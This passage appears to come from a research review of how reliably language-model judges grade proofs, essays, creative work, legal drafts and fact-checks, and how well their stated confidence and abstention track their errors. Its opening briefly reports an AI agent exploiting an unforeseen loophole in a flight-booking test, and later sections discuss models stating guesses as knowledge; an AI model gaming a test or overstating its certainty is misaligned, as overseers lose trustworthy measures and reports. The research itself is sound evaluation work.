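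This is sensible, but it works only for surprises that the evaluator has planned. Gonzalez and colleagues don't mention planting false statements, so the ones in their problem set were probably mistakes. The flight-booking test that Anthropic describes has the same difficulty. Nobody had foreseen the loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found, so nobody could have told the grader to accept it. Anthropic describes a single case and gives no rate, but the case shows that the problem extends beyond exam answers to the work of AI agents.

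### Answers that are hardly answers at all

The judges in *QEDBENCH* sometimes gave credit to responses that contained no proof. When a solver's connection timed out, its submission consisted of the problem statement and an error message. Human graders gave these submissions zero, as the rubric requires for a missing proof. One judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, gave one of them 0.5 and another 0.25. In its justification for the 0.5, it wrote that the submission contained no mathematical argument and that the credit was for including the problem and its formatting.

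GPT-5.2 Pro also gave 0.25 to a response that proved an unrelated theorem in a task about minimum spanning trees. It identified the proof as irrelevant to the question but gave some credit for its coherence. The rubric lists this case too, under the score of zero.

The most likely cause of these marks is a general tendency to avoid giving zero. The judge described each response accurately, so lack of knowledge can't explain the marks, and neither can a missing rule. The order of the task may have contributed, because the judge had to return a score first and then justify it. If it had described the response first, it might have matched that description to the bottom of the scale. An evaluator doesn't need a better judge to handle blank or failed responses, since a few lines of ordinary code can find an error message.

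Changing the rubric reduced one kind of disagreement with the experts but increased another. Gonzalez and colleagues had the judges grade the proofs again with a rubric that forbids advanced theorems unless the solver derives them. DeepSeek-V3 now passed 35.1% of the proofs that the experts had failed, down from 39.6%, but it also failed 16.1% of those they had passed, up from 12.3%. The experts had used the original rubric, under which a proof that takes an unusual, more advanced route is correct. Such a proof is deficient under the new rubric, so some of the extra rejections followed the new rubric correctly.

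### Judging originality

Creative answers are supposed to be unexpected. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges on three kinds of work, each with items labelled creative or uncreative. They report results for the best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The first set contains 150 film plots by people, labelled creative, and 150 by language models, labelled uncreative. The machine plots are often formulaic. In several, for example, a character's life or journey "takes a turn when" something happens. Lu and colleagues counted the judge as calling a plot creative if it scored the plot at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three of the human plots and none of the machine plots met that standard, so the judge's verdicts were right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing.

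The judge failed mainly because it was too strict, not because it couldn't recognise originality, so a lower pass mark would have helped a great deal. On average, it gave the human plots 2.69 and the machine plots 2.02, a difference of about one standard deviation. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen human plot would outscore a machine plot about three times in four. The human annotators who checked the three datasets did no better, choosing the item labelled creative in 73% of pairs.

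Even so, the judge may have been responding to style rather than originality. Every human plot counts as creative and every machine plot as uncreative, so a judge that only marked down the style of machine-written plots would also do well.

The second set pairs unusual solutions to practical problems with conventional ones. Each problem involves achieving something with objects that weren't designed for it. The judge gave most solutions the same label, but Lu and colleagues' text and figure caption differ on whether that label was "conventional" or "unconventional". When they asked the judge whether a solution was unconventional instead of whether it was conventional, its overall preference changed, and about 20% of its verdicts on individual solutions contradicted its earlier ones.

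Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency. Lu and colleagues report that a judge's repeated judgments of the same item were only 40% consistent over three runs. Kim and colleagues subtracted such inconsistency in their test of reversed scales, but Lu and colleagues didn't subtract it from the 20%. A change in the overall preference is harder to explain as random variation, so the wording probably mattered, but the 20% doesn't show how much.

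On the third set, the judge had almost no success in telling accepted machine-learning papers from rejected ones. It rated the introductions of 513 accepted and 513 rejected papers. Lu and colleagues had grouped the papers so that the accepted and rejected ones were similarly sound and well presented. Accepted papers averaged 2.84 and rejected ones 2.85. The judge's scores for the papers' contribution had a correlation of only 0.16 with the human reviewers' scores, and no other judge's correlation was above 0.23.

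The judge's ignorance is a serious possible explanation here, since nobody can tell whether an idea is new without knowing earlier work. But reviewers' scores are also a noisy measure of originality, and the reviewers had read the whole paper. The experiment can't show how much each factor contributed.

### What sample answers do to unusual essays

Yeadon and colleagues also had their five judges mark 55 sets of short physics essays, some by people and some by AI. Without guidance, the judges gave an average mark of 52 out of 100, while the human markers gave 66. Adding the official marking guidance raised the judges' average only to 54. When the prompt also included five sample sets of essays with their human marks, it rose to 64.

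This is the kind of test that Rao and Callison-Burch proposed for judges that mark essays too low. The result supports their idea that such judges are not calibrated to the human markers' scale. With the samples, the average error fell from 13 marks to three, but the judges did not get better at ranking the essays as people did, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.03. The judges had learned where marks usually fall, and their marks were more tightly bunched than the human ones.

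A judge like this would probably give an outstanding essay in an unusual form a mark near the middle. The data can't show whether that happened, because the human markers barely agreed on how to rank the essays either. The average correlation between pairs of markers was 0.05, so their marks couldn't reliably identify the outstanding essays.

The essays also provide some evidence on whether judges favour familiar text. The human markers gave essays by people and by AI almost identical average marks. The judges gave the AI essays lower marks in nearly all conditions, the opposite of what would happen if they favoured machine-written style. This isn't a direct test of familiarity, because Yeadon and colleagues didn't measure how predictable each essay was to each judge.

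### High marks for bad legal judgments

On the Polish appeal-chamber exam, an LLM judge accepted work that experts rejected. For the written part, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* had three models draft a legal judgment from the facts of a case. The official examining committee graded the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, using criteria taken from the committee's documents. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

| Draft by | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
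|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The committee and GPT-4o disagreed most about the use of legal provisions, which was worth 30 points. The committee gave all three drafts zero, while GPT-4o gave each 28. Claude's draft, for example, misapplied several provisions and cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4o's marks were far from any the committee considered, whereas in the Thai bar exam the main LLM judges' marks for the disputed essays fell between those of the human examiners.

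Good presentation alone does not explain GPT-4o's high marks. The committee remarked that GPT-4.1's draft looked legitimate until one read it carefully, but Bielik's draft had no complete header, no signatures and no proper identification of the parties, and it resembled an outline more than a ruling. The committee gave Bielik's draft 1 point out of 20 for construction, and GPT-4o gave it 15. A judge misled only by presentation should have marked this draft much lower than the others.

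Ignorance of Polish procurement law may have contributed to the high marks. That explanation is weaker if GPT-4o also received the correct legal analysis, as *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* states in its results section, but the paper's description of the set-up mentions only the criteria and the draft. General leniency fits the marks best, since GPT-4o gave 85 or more to everything it marked.

The experiment can't settle the matter because it used only three drafts and one judge, GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models. All three drafts were bad, so nobody knows what score GPT-4o would have given a good one. The committee also graded human candidates in the same round. If GPT-4o had marked some of the passing scripts and given them about 90 as well, it would be clear that it could barely tell good legal work from bad. If it had scored a passing script with an unusual but valid line of argument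 well below the other passing scripts, that would have been evidence that it missed the merit of an answer it did not expect, which is what the Polish results are sometimes taken to show.

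## Does a judge's stated confidence fall when it is likely to be wrong?

Most of the judges described so far returned a mark or a verdict without indicating how sure they were. If a judge's confidence fell on every case it couldn't judge well, an evaluator could send those cases to a person and trust the rest. Confidence often does fall on such cases, but usually by much less than accuracy does.

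### Ways to measure a judge's confidence

The simplest way to measure a judge's confidence is to ask for it. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the judge is prompted to pick the better of two answers and write a confidence score from 0 to 100. This works with any model. But the model generates the score in the same way as any other text, so the score may reflect how people write about confidence as much as the real chance of error. People tend to state confidence in multiples of 5%, for example. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person would die and to state their confidence in the guess. Non-reasoning models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, and reasoning models did so in 61%.

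An evaluator can instead look at the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next tokens. If the judge has to answer "A" or "B" and gives these tokens the raw scores l_A and l_B, then

p(A) = e^(l_A) / (e^(l_A) + e^(l_B))

and the confidence is the larger of p(A) and p(B). In a two-way choice it can't be lower than 50%. Many commercial providers don't reveal these probabilities, and they can mislead when the judge reasons in writing first. As Michael and colleagues point out, a model that has just written that the answer must be C will then give the token "C" a very high probability, even if its reasoning was poor.

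The other common method is to run the judge several times with some randomness and count how often it gives the same verdict. If eight of ten runs favour answer A, the confidence in A is 80%. Ten runs take ten times as much computation as one. The method also measures consistency, so if a misconception leads the judge to make the same mistake in every run, the judge will appear certain.

*Jagged Judges* (2026) extends the idea by challenging the judge's verdict, once or repeatedly, to see whether it holds. When judges changed their verdicts, they went from right to wrong far more often than from wrong to right. Some of this imbalance is expected from any judge that is usually right. A judge with 80% accuracy that changed its verdicts at random would make four correct verdicts wrong for every wrong one it fixed.

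### How overconfident are judges?

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* compares the three common methods on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The paper tests 14 judges from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the expected calibration error for eight of them, in percentage points.

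| Judge | Right verdicts | Error, written number | Error, ten runs | Error, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 11.8 | 13.0 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 16.0 | 18.5 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18.0 | 34.5 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 60% | 31.0 | 15.1 | |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

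(The accuracies are from the test with written numbers. Taking the majority verdict of ten runs raised DeepSeek-R1 to 85% and R1-Distill-Llama to 72%, and changed the others little.)

Most of the judges wrote confidence scores near the top of the scale. Mistral-Nemo's scores were within ten points of one end or the other for 89% of its verdicts, almost certainly the top in nearly every case, and only 20% of those verdicts were right. Running a judge ten times and using the agreement between runs as its confidence didn't reliably help. GPT-4o was right half the time, and its calibration error of 47 points implies that about 97% of its runs agreed with the majority verdict. A majority vote across different models did better, getting 80% of the pairs right with a calibration error of 10.8 points. That was lower than any single judge's error with written scores, presumably because different models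 make partly different mistakes.

The largest calibration errors in the table may be misleading, because Mistral-Nemo's accuracy is far below the 50% expected from guessing, and the paper doesn't explain why. The researchers may have counted a verdict as correct only if the judge reached it with the answers in both orders, as Singh and colleagues did, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%. The calibration error would then compare the judge's confidence in a single verdict with how often it got both verdicts right.

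*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) mainly proposes reading confidence from a judge's internal states, but it also tested written confidence on JudgeBench and found much smaller errors. Its 70-billion-parameter Llama had a calibration error of 14.5 points, compared with 47.4 for a Llama of the same size in the other paper. The researchers had the judge reason and describe its uncertainty before giving a verdict, and they report that this kind of prompt improves calibration. The Llama versions may also differ. Judges were overconfident in both experiments, but the amount evidently depends a good deal on how the evaluator asks for confidence and scores it.

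### Harder cases for judges

Radharapu and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on whether a judge's confidence falls enough on hard cases. They tested the same judges on RewardBench, an easier benchmark made up largely of chat. The last column of the table gives each judge's AUROC on JudgeBench, which is how often the judge gives a higher written confidence to a randomly drawn correct verdict than to a randomly drawn incorrect one. A judge whose confidence carried no information would score 50%.

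| Judge | Calibration error, RewardBench | Calibration error, JudgeBench | AUROC, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 3.8 | 18.8 | 47% |
| Llama 70B | 4.5 | 14.5 | 58% |
| Qwen 32B | 2.7 | 10.7 | 69% |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.7 | 26.3 | 54% |
| J1 Llama 70B | 7.8 | 15.5 | 62% |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 4.3 | 11.3 | 69% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.9 | 12.7 | 64% |

(The J1 judges are versions of Llama and Qwen fine-tuned for judging.)

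Every judge was worse calibrated on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark. Radharapu and colleagues explain that high confidence looks well calibrated on RewardBench because the judges are usually right there. J1 Llama 8B had a calibration error of under one point on RewardBench and 26 points on JudgeBench, so a team that checked it only on RewardBench would have missed the problem.

Written confidence helps a little in finding wrong verdicts on hard cases, as measured by AUROC. A correct verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one about seven times in ten for the best judges, and close to half the time for the two small Llama judges. A measure based on token probabilities did worse for most judges, with AUROC ranging from 44% to 64%.

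These cases are new in that they come from a different and harder benchmark. The experiment doesn't separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. Doing so would require equally hard cases that differ in how closely they resemble what the judge has seen.

### Harder questions for models in general

There is more research on models that answer questions themselves than on judges. This evidence is indirect, since a model may assess its own answer differently from someone else's, but researchers can control the difficulty of the questions more closely.

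Michael and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets and found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. GPT-4o was more confident on logic puzzles from the American law-school entrance test, where it got 36% right with a confidence of 86%, than on reading-comprehension questions, where it got 93% right with an average confidence of 79%. However, only 86 of the puzzles remained after the researchers removed unusable responses.

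LifeEval tests models on guessing a person's age at death, and varies the difficulty by allowing a margin of error of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true probability that a guess falls within the margin. When the margin narrowed from 20 years to one, the models' average confidence fell from 81% to 34%, while the true probability fell from 92% to about 10%. Confidence therefore fell only a little over half as much as it should have.

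Reasoning models adjusted their confidence better. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for non-reasoning models. Some reasoning models may have learned the life tables in training, but two Claude reasoning models whose answers showed almost no sign of this also adjusted much better than most non-reasoning models.

One question set is closer to judging. The models read a short passage, a question and a supplied answer, and gave the probability that the answer was correct. About 52% of the answers were correct. OpenAI's o3 averaged 54%, with a calibration error of 2 points. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%, so it rated nearly every answer as likely to be correct. However, the prompt told the models that the answer was their own and that they must not change it. Ordinary judges aren't told this, and it may have made some models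 defend the answer.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. A model that guesses among four options and states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 6.9 |
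| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 8.6 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 77% | 0.117 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 34.4 |

The best models matched the volunteer, who had internet access but only a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst was one of the newest. The severe overconfidence of 2024's models is therefore no longer universal, but a team can't assume that a recent model is free of it, particularly a small, cheap model used to judge in bulk.

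### What happens when information is missing?

A quarter of the ConfidenceBench questions are about facts that a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models usually answered these with a confidence of about 25%. Even Flash-Lite, which was badly overconfident elsewhere, was slightly underconfident here. The prompt made this easier by defining 25 as a random guess among the four options, but the models still had to recognise which questions they could only guess at.

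Models do worse when it is harder to see that something is missing. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They then replaced the correct option in each question with one stating that there was not enough information to determine the answer.

| Model | Mean confidence, correct option present | Mean confidence, correct option removed | Wrong with at least 80% confidence, after removal |
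|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 87% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91% | 97% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 100% | 76% |

GPT-5's confidence fell by 12 points, while its accuracy fell from 83% to 19%, counting the new option as right. The two small open models became more confident. Mistral's written confidence differed sharply from its token probabilities, which averaged only 66% for the options it chose.

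The mean confidence includes cases where a model correctly chose the new option, so the last column is a better guide to harmful overconfidence. GPT-5 chose a wrong answer for 81% of the questions, but was at least 80% confident in only about a quarter of those answers. The wording of the new option may also have made models less likely to choose it. If a question contains all the information a doctor needs but the right answer is missing from the list, a model might reasonably reject "insufficient information" and pick the nearest alternative.

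In a separate test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept the options unchanged and added warnings that clinical details might be missing. Confidence barely changed, which they interpret as a failure to account for uncertainty. But the questions were the same and accuracy hardly changed either, so even a well-calibrated model's confidence would not be expected to fall.

A pilot test in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) suggests that a much newer model, GPT-6 Luna, has a similar problem in law. Luna had to choose the correct legal holding from a list. When none of the listed holdings was correct, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Luna's calibration error was 29 points, compared with 7 and 8 on the same items for two decision models of the kind that Rao and Callison-Burch also tested. Luna's stated confidence was still somewhat useful, because rejecting every answer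 below 90% confidence removed many of the wrong choices.

Confidence seems to fall most when a question is obviously unanswerable. But a case beyond a judge's ability usually looks much like any other, so the judge's confidence may not fall much. A wrong proof has the same layout as a correct one, and nothing in a finance question shows that the judge would have answered it wrongly.

### Why doesn't confidence fall further?

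One explanation is that training and testing reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance p of being right should then guess. If a wrong answer instead costs t points, guessing pays only when p − t(1 − p) is positive, that is, when

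p > t / (1 + t)

If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%. If it loses three points, the threshold rises to 75%. Tahermazandarani and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results but do not test it.

The reward for guessing could explain why models answer when they should decline, but not why they state high confidence in the answer. A model can guess and say that it is guessing, as most did with the Madrid kiosk. A pairwise judge usually has to pick a winner anyway, so the reward for guessing would affect its stated confidence only if training had also taught it to describe guesses as knowledge.

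Preference training might teach models to sound sure, because developers train them on human ratings of their answers and people may prefer answers that sound sure. Michael and colleagues suggest this, but none of these experiments compares the same model before and after preference training. Their results also fit the idea imperfectly. A model that had simply learned to sound sure should be overconfident on easy questions too, but most of their models were underconfident on the easiest sets.

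A simpler account fits that pattern better. Michael and colleagues note that if confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, it will move less than accuracy does. Suppose

confidence = m + b × (accuracy − m)

with b between 0 and 1. Overconfidence is then (1 − b) × (m − accuracy), which is positive when accuracy is below m and negative when it is above. A line through the LifeEval averages for the one-year and 20-year margins has b = 0.56 and m = 66%. The judges' results on RewardBench and JudgeBench fit the same account, because their confidence was close to their accuracy on the easier benchmark and too high on the harder one. But the account describes the failure more than it explains it, since it leaves open why b is so low for some models. More reasoning may raise it. GPT-5's Brier score on ConfidenceBench improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with the standard setting,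 though the high setting did no better, at 0.121.

The output format probably also contributes. The prompt in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* allows only two verdicts, with no tie, and puts the confidence score before the explanation. A judge that doesn't reason beforehand therefore has to give a score before writing anything that might lower its confidence. But adding an option to express doubt isn't enough. The medical models could choose "insufficient information", and did so in only 16% to 38% of the cases where it was the intended answer.

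### How judges treat hedged answers

Judges may also help make other models sound confident. If a judge marks down answers that contain words like "perhaps", and a developer uses its verdicts as a training reward, the trained model will learn to leave those words out.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested part of this by adding words of doubt or emphasis to candidate answers without changing the subject or the question. The added words affected the verdicts of all five judges. More capable judges were generally less affected, but words of doubt still swayed GPT-4o when it graded answers to factual questions. GPT-4o was the most robust of the five when comparing two responses to an instruction.

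In the comparisons, adding emphatic words to one response made judges choose the other, neutral one more often. Training a model on these judges' verdicts would therefore be more likely to produce plain statements than emphatic ones. A model that states everything plainly can still mislead, because readers can't tell its guesses from facts. None of these experiments trained a model this way, so they don't show how large the effect would be or whether it would extend to the confidence numbers a model writes when asked.

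When two answers are both correct and the facts are well established, a judge can reasonably prefer the one that hedges less, because needless hedging makes an answer less useful. But a judge that doesn't know enough about the subject can't tell needless hedging from justified doubt, so it is most likely to penalise honest uncertainty on the questions where readers need it most.

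## Why do judges give a verdict when they may withhold one?

An evaluator can let a judge abstain, either by declining to give a verdict or by choosing a label such as "not enough evidence". Judges often fail to abstain when they should. The most direct findings come from fact-checking experiments, where a judge reads a claim and decides whether the evidence supports it. The evidence in these experiments is mixed or incomplete but the claims are ordinary, so the experiments don't directly test what a judge does with an unfamiliar kind of answer.

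### Taking a side when the evidence conflicts

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tests judges on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence that annotators collected. Each claim is labelled supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. The title refers to a judge choosing "supports" or "refutes" when the label is "conflicting". The judges received the annotators' evidence, so a failed search can't explain their verdicts.

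One claim in AVeriTeC is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. AVeriTeC labels the claim conflicting. By majority vote, a panel of three judges (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) labeled it refuted, with a mean confidence of 0.96.

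The table shows how often the panel and four newer judges took a side when the label said they shouldn't.

| Judge | Conflicting evidence (150 claims) | Not enough evidence (35 claims) | Conflicting evidence, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 18.7% | 17% | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 9% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 29% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20% | 59% |

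The main prompt, used for the first two columns, strongly encouraged the label "conflicting". It listed four situations that call for the label, told judges not to turn a conflict into "refutes", and gave three examples that all ended in "conflicting". With a short prompt that only named the four labels and explained each in a few words, all four judges took a side on about 60% of the conflicting claims. An ordinary evaluation prompt is probably closer to the short one. (Xu gives contradictory accounts of whether the detailed prompt also made judges call more one-sided claims conflicting.)

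Most of the judges took a side about as often when evidence was missing as when it conflicted, although 35 claims are too few for a close comparison. The exact rates are also unstable. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through a different hosting company, with the same prompt and settings, 22% of its verdicts changed, and it took a side on 39% of the claims with conflicting evidence instead of 48%.

All these rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, which Xu tried to validate but couldn't. Two people applied the same written rubric to 20 trial claims. One chose three claims on which a judge should report a conflict and the other chose two, with no overlap. Xu abandoned the full check and reports no rate confirmed by human reviewers.

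The face-mask claim is about masks in general, but the evidence is about N-95 masks and, according to Xu's longer description, concerns a rise in carbon dioxide rather than a lack of oxygen. Many careful readers would also call the claim refuted, so some of the verdicts that Xu counts as errors may be reasonable, though they still depart from the prompt's instructions.

### Do judges miss the conflict?

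A judge might take a side because it missed the evidence on the other side. To test this, Xu asked each judge, in a new conversation, whether the evidence contained material passages both for and against the claim. The judge had to quote one of each, and the question didn't mention verdicts or fact-checking.

GPT-5.6 Terra found evidence on both sides for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. On one-sided claims they had judged correctly, the two judges reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively, so the question wasn't simply prompting them to find conflicts everywhere. Xu drew no conclusion about the other two judges because they found two-sided evidence in only 56% and 54% of the claims they had labelled conflicting, so the question wasn't a reliable test for them.

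In a second test, the judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. When Terra and Sonnet 5 still took a side on a conflicting claim, their lists contained opposing evidence about two thirds of the time (18 of 27 cases for Terra and 23 of 33 for Sonnet 5).

Xu concludes that recognising a conflict and acting on it are separate steps, and that a judge can do the first without the second. The evidence for this is good for these two judges, but it leaves two other explanations open. A judge that finds a conflict when asked may not have noticed it while forming its verdict, or it may have noticed both sides and decided that one was much stronger. The prompt did not allow judges to settle a conflict that way, but people often do so when they weigh evidence.

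Xu also turned the models' reasoning off or to its minimum, so they wrote one to three sentences before each verdict. Reasoning nearly eliminated rule-breaking in the TradeoffBench experiments, so these judges might have taken sides less often if they had been allowed to reason more.

### Does reasoning make models more willing to abstain?

Reasoning can also have the opposite effect. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. This is only indirect evidence about judges, because the models were answering questions rather than judging answers.

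Two models trained to reason abstained 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer, much like the split between recognition and commitment that Xu found. Allowing them to reason at greater length raised their accuracy on reasoning tasks but generally made them abstain less. Increasing a Llama model's size from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to abstention.

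The two findings on reasoning are compatible. The TradeoffBench judges had an explicit rule for when to withhold a verdict, while the AbstentionBench models had to notice for themselves that something was missing. Training that mostly rewards reaching an answer gives models little practice at noticing missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this explanation in Tülu models saved at different stages of training, where the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention.

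However, the comparison of reasoning and ordinary models covers only two pairs of models, all now old. A small Llama model classified which responses were abstentions, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people checked. The direction of the effect is more credible than the 24% figure.

Newer models still have trouble abstaining, as GPT-6 Luna did in the pilot test on legal holdings. In the main experiment of *Commit or Abstain?*, six generative models could answer "none of these", but they still picked a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model) of the 1,670 items where none was correct. All six ran with little or no reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether more reasoning would have helped.

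### Filling in what is missing

A verdict is sometimes possible even when information is missing. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) used 16 medical scoring systems to test whether models can tell when missing information prevents a verdict. One of these systems, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

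Let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals that the missing facts allow, and let T be the threshold. The case is settled if

S_min ≥ T or S_max < T

A patient who has had a stroke is at high risk even if nobody has measured their blood pressure. But suppose a 60-year-old has high blood pressure, no heart failure and no earlier stroke, and nobody knows whether they have diabetes. Their score could be 1 or 2 depending on the answer, so the correct verdict is "unable to determine". A definite verdict has to hold whatever the missing facts are, just as Pan and colleagues' test for rubrics requires a verdict to hold under every permitted weighting.

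Watanabe and colleagues tested each model only on scoring systems it had explained correctly. The models were nearly always right when they had complete information. The table shows their accuracy when information was missing. The cautious prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and told the model to choose "unable to determine" when uncertain.

| Model | Settled cases, plain prompt | Settled cases, cautious prompt | Open cases, plain prompt | Open cases, cautious prompt |
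|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| o3-pro | 97% | 97% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 86% | 57% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 89% | 32% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 72% | 62% | 69% |

The models gave unjustified verdicts on open cases much more often than they withheld verdicts on settled ones. A physician read 125 wrong answers that came with written reasoning and found that 102 rested on a plausible guess about the missing fact. In another 18, the model treated the missing fact as a reason to abstain or to choose the more serious verdict as a precaution. Unjustified verdicts and unnecessary abstentions both come from not checking whether the missing fact could change the verdict.

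In tests by Watanabe and colleagues, a cautious prompt improved accuracy on open cases without reducing it on settled ones for six of eight models. Each percentage rests on only about 20 to 30 cases, so small differences mean little, but GPT-5.2's rise from 11% to 57% is large. These results contradict the researchers' claim that reducing premature verdicts inevitably increases needless abstention, which they base on a correlation of −0.45 between accuracy on settled cases and accuracy on open ones across models and prompts.

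A judge may also give a verdict because the text it is given is on the right subject, even if that text doesn't settle the claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checking system that used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as its judge. The system searched small collections of passages before judging 65 claims based on Wikipedia, for which the correct label was "not enough information". For 39 of the claims, the collection had nothing on the subject, and the system got one wrong. For the other 26, the collection had sentences about a closely related claim, and the system got 15 wrong.

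The system got 49 of these 65 claims right, but only 14 when it could search all of Wikipedia. Nearly all its errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". Some of those verdicts may be correct, because Wikipedia may contain evidence that the annotators did not find. But the system showed the same tendency with the small collections, where it had only about 50 passages to search.

Judges can usually ignore text that merely resembles evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) replaced all the evidence for 300 claims with passages written for other claims on related topics. The systems they tested gave a definite verdict on only 7% to 14% of the claims, and some of those verdicts may have come from what the models already knew.

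### What too much abstention costs

Making a judge more cautious can reduce unjustified verdicts, but it usually reduces correct ones too. Xu tried several remedies with the panel of three judges.

| Method | Took a side, of 150 conflicting claims | Right verdict, of 100 one-sided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 28 | 78 |
| "Conflicting" if any judge chooses it | 15 | 67 |
| Withhold verdicts below 0.90 mean confidence | 16 | 65 |
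| Separate check for mixed evidence | 15 | 65 |
| Separate check and confidence threshold | 9 | 56 |

Every remedy left some unjustified verdicts. The confidence threshold couldn't separate them well from correct ones, because the panel's mean confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly took a side and 0.93 when it was right. The majority vote hid some useful disagreement, since in 13 of 27 unjustified verdicts two judges had outvoted a third that declined to take a side. But withholding the verdict after every such dissent also removed 11 correct verdicts.

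On an ordinary mix of claims, the strictest remedy would withhold many more correct verdicts for each unjustified one it prevented. Xu deliberately included many conflicting claims, but in AVeriTeC's development set only 38 of 500 claims are conflicting, while 427 are supported or refuted. At the rates in the table, the remedy would prevent about 5 unjustified verdicts there and withhold about 94 correct ones. A person could decide the withheld cases, but would have far more work.

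Having each judge list the evidence on both sides before giving a verdict had mixed results. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims, but it wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. The step helped gpt-oss-120b without measurably increasing false conflicts, but it did not help Mistral Small 4.

Rules that force a judge to abstain can do more harm than good. In the first study by Pavlíček and colleagues, software changed a verdict to "not enough information" if the judge's own notes didn't support the original verdict. On 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts. Ten went from right to wrong, five went from wrong to right, and nine were wrong both before and after. On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, the rules cut correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

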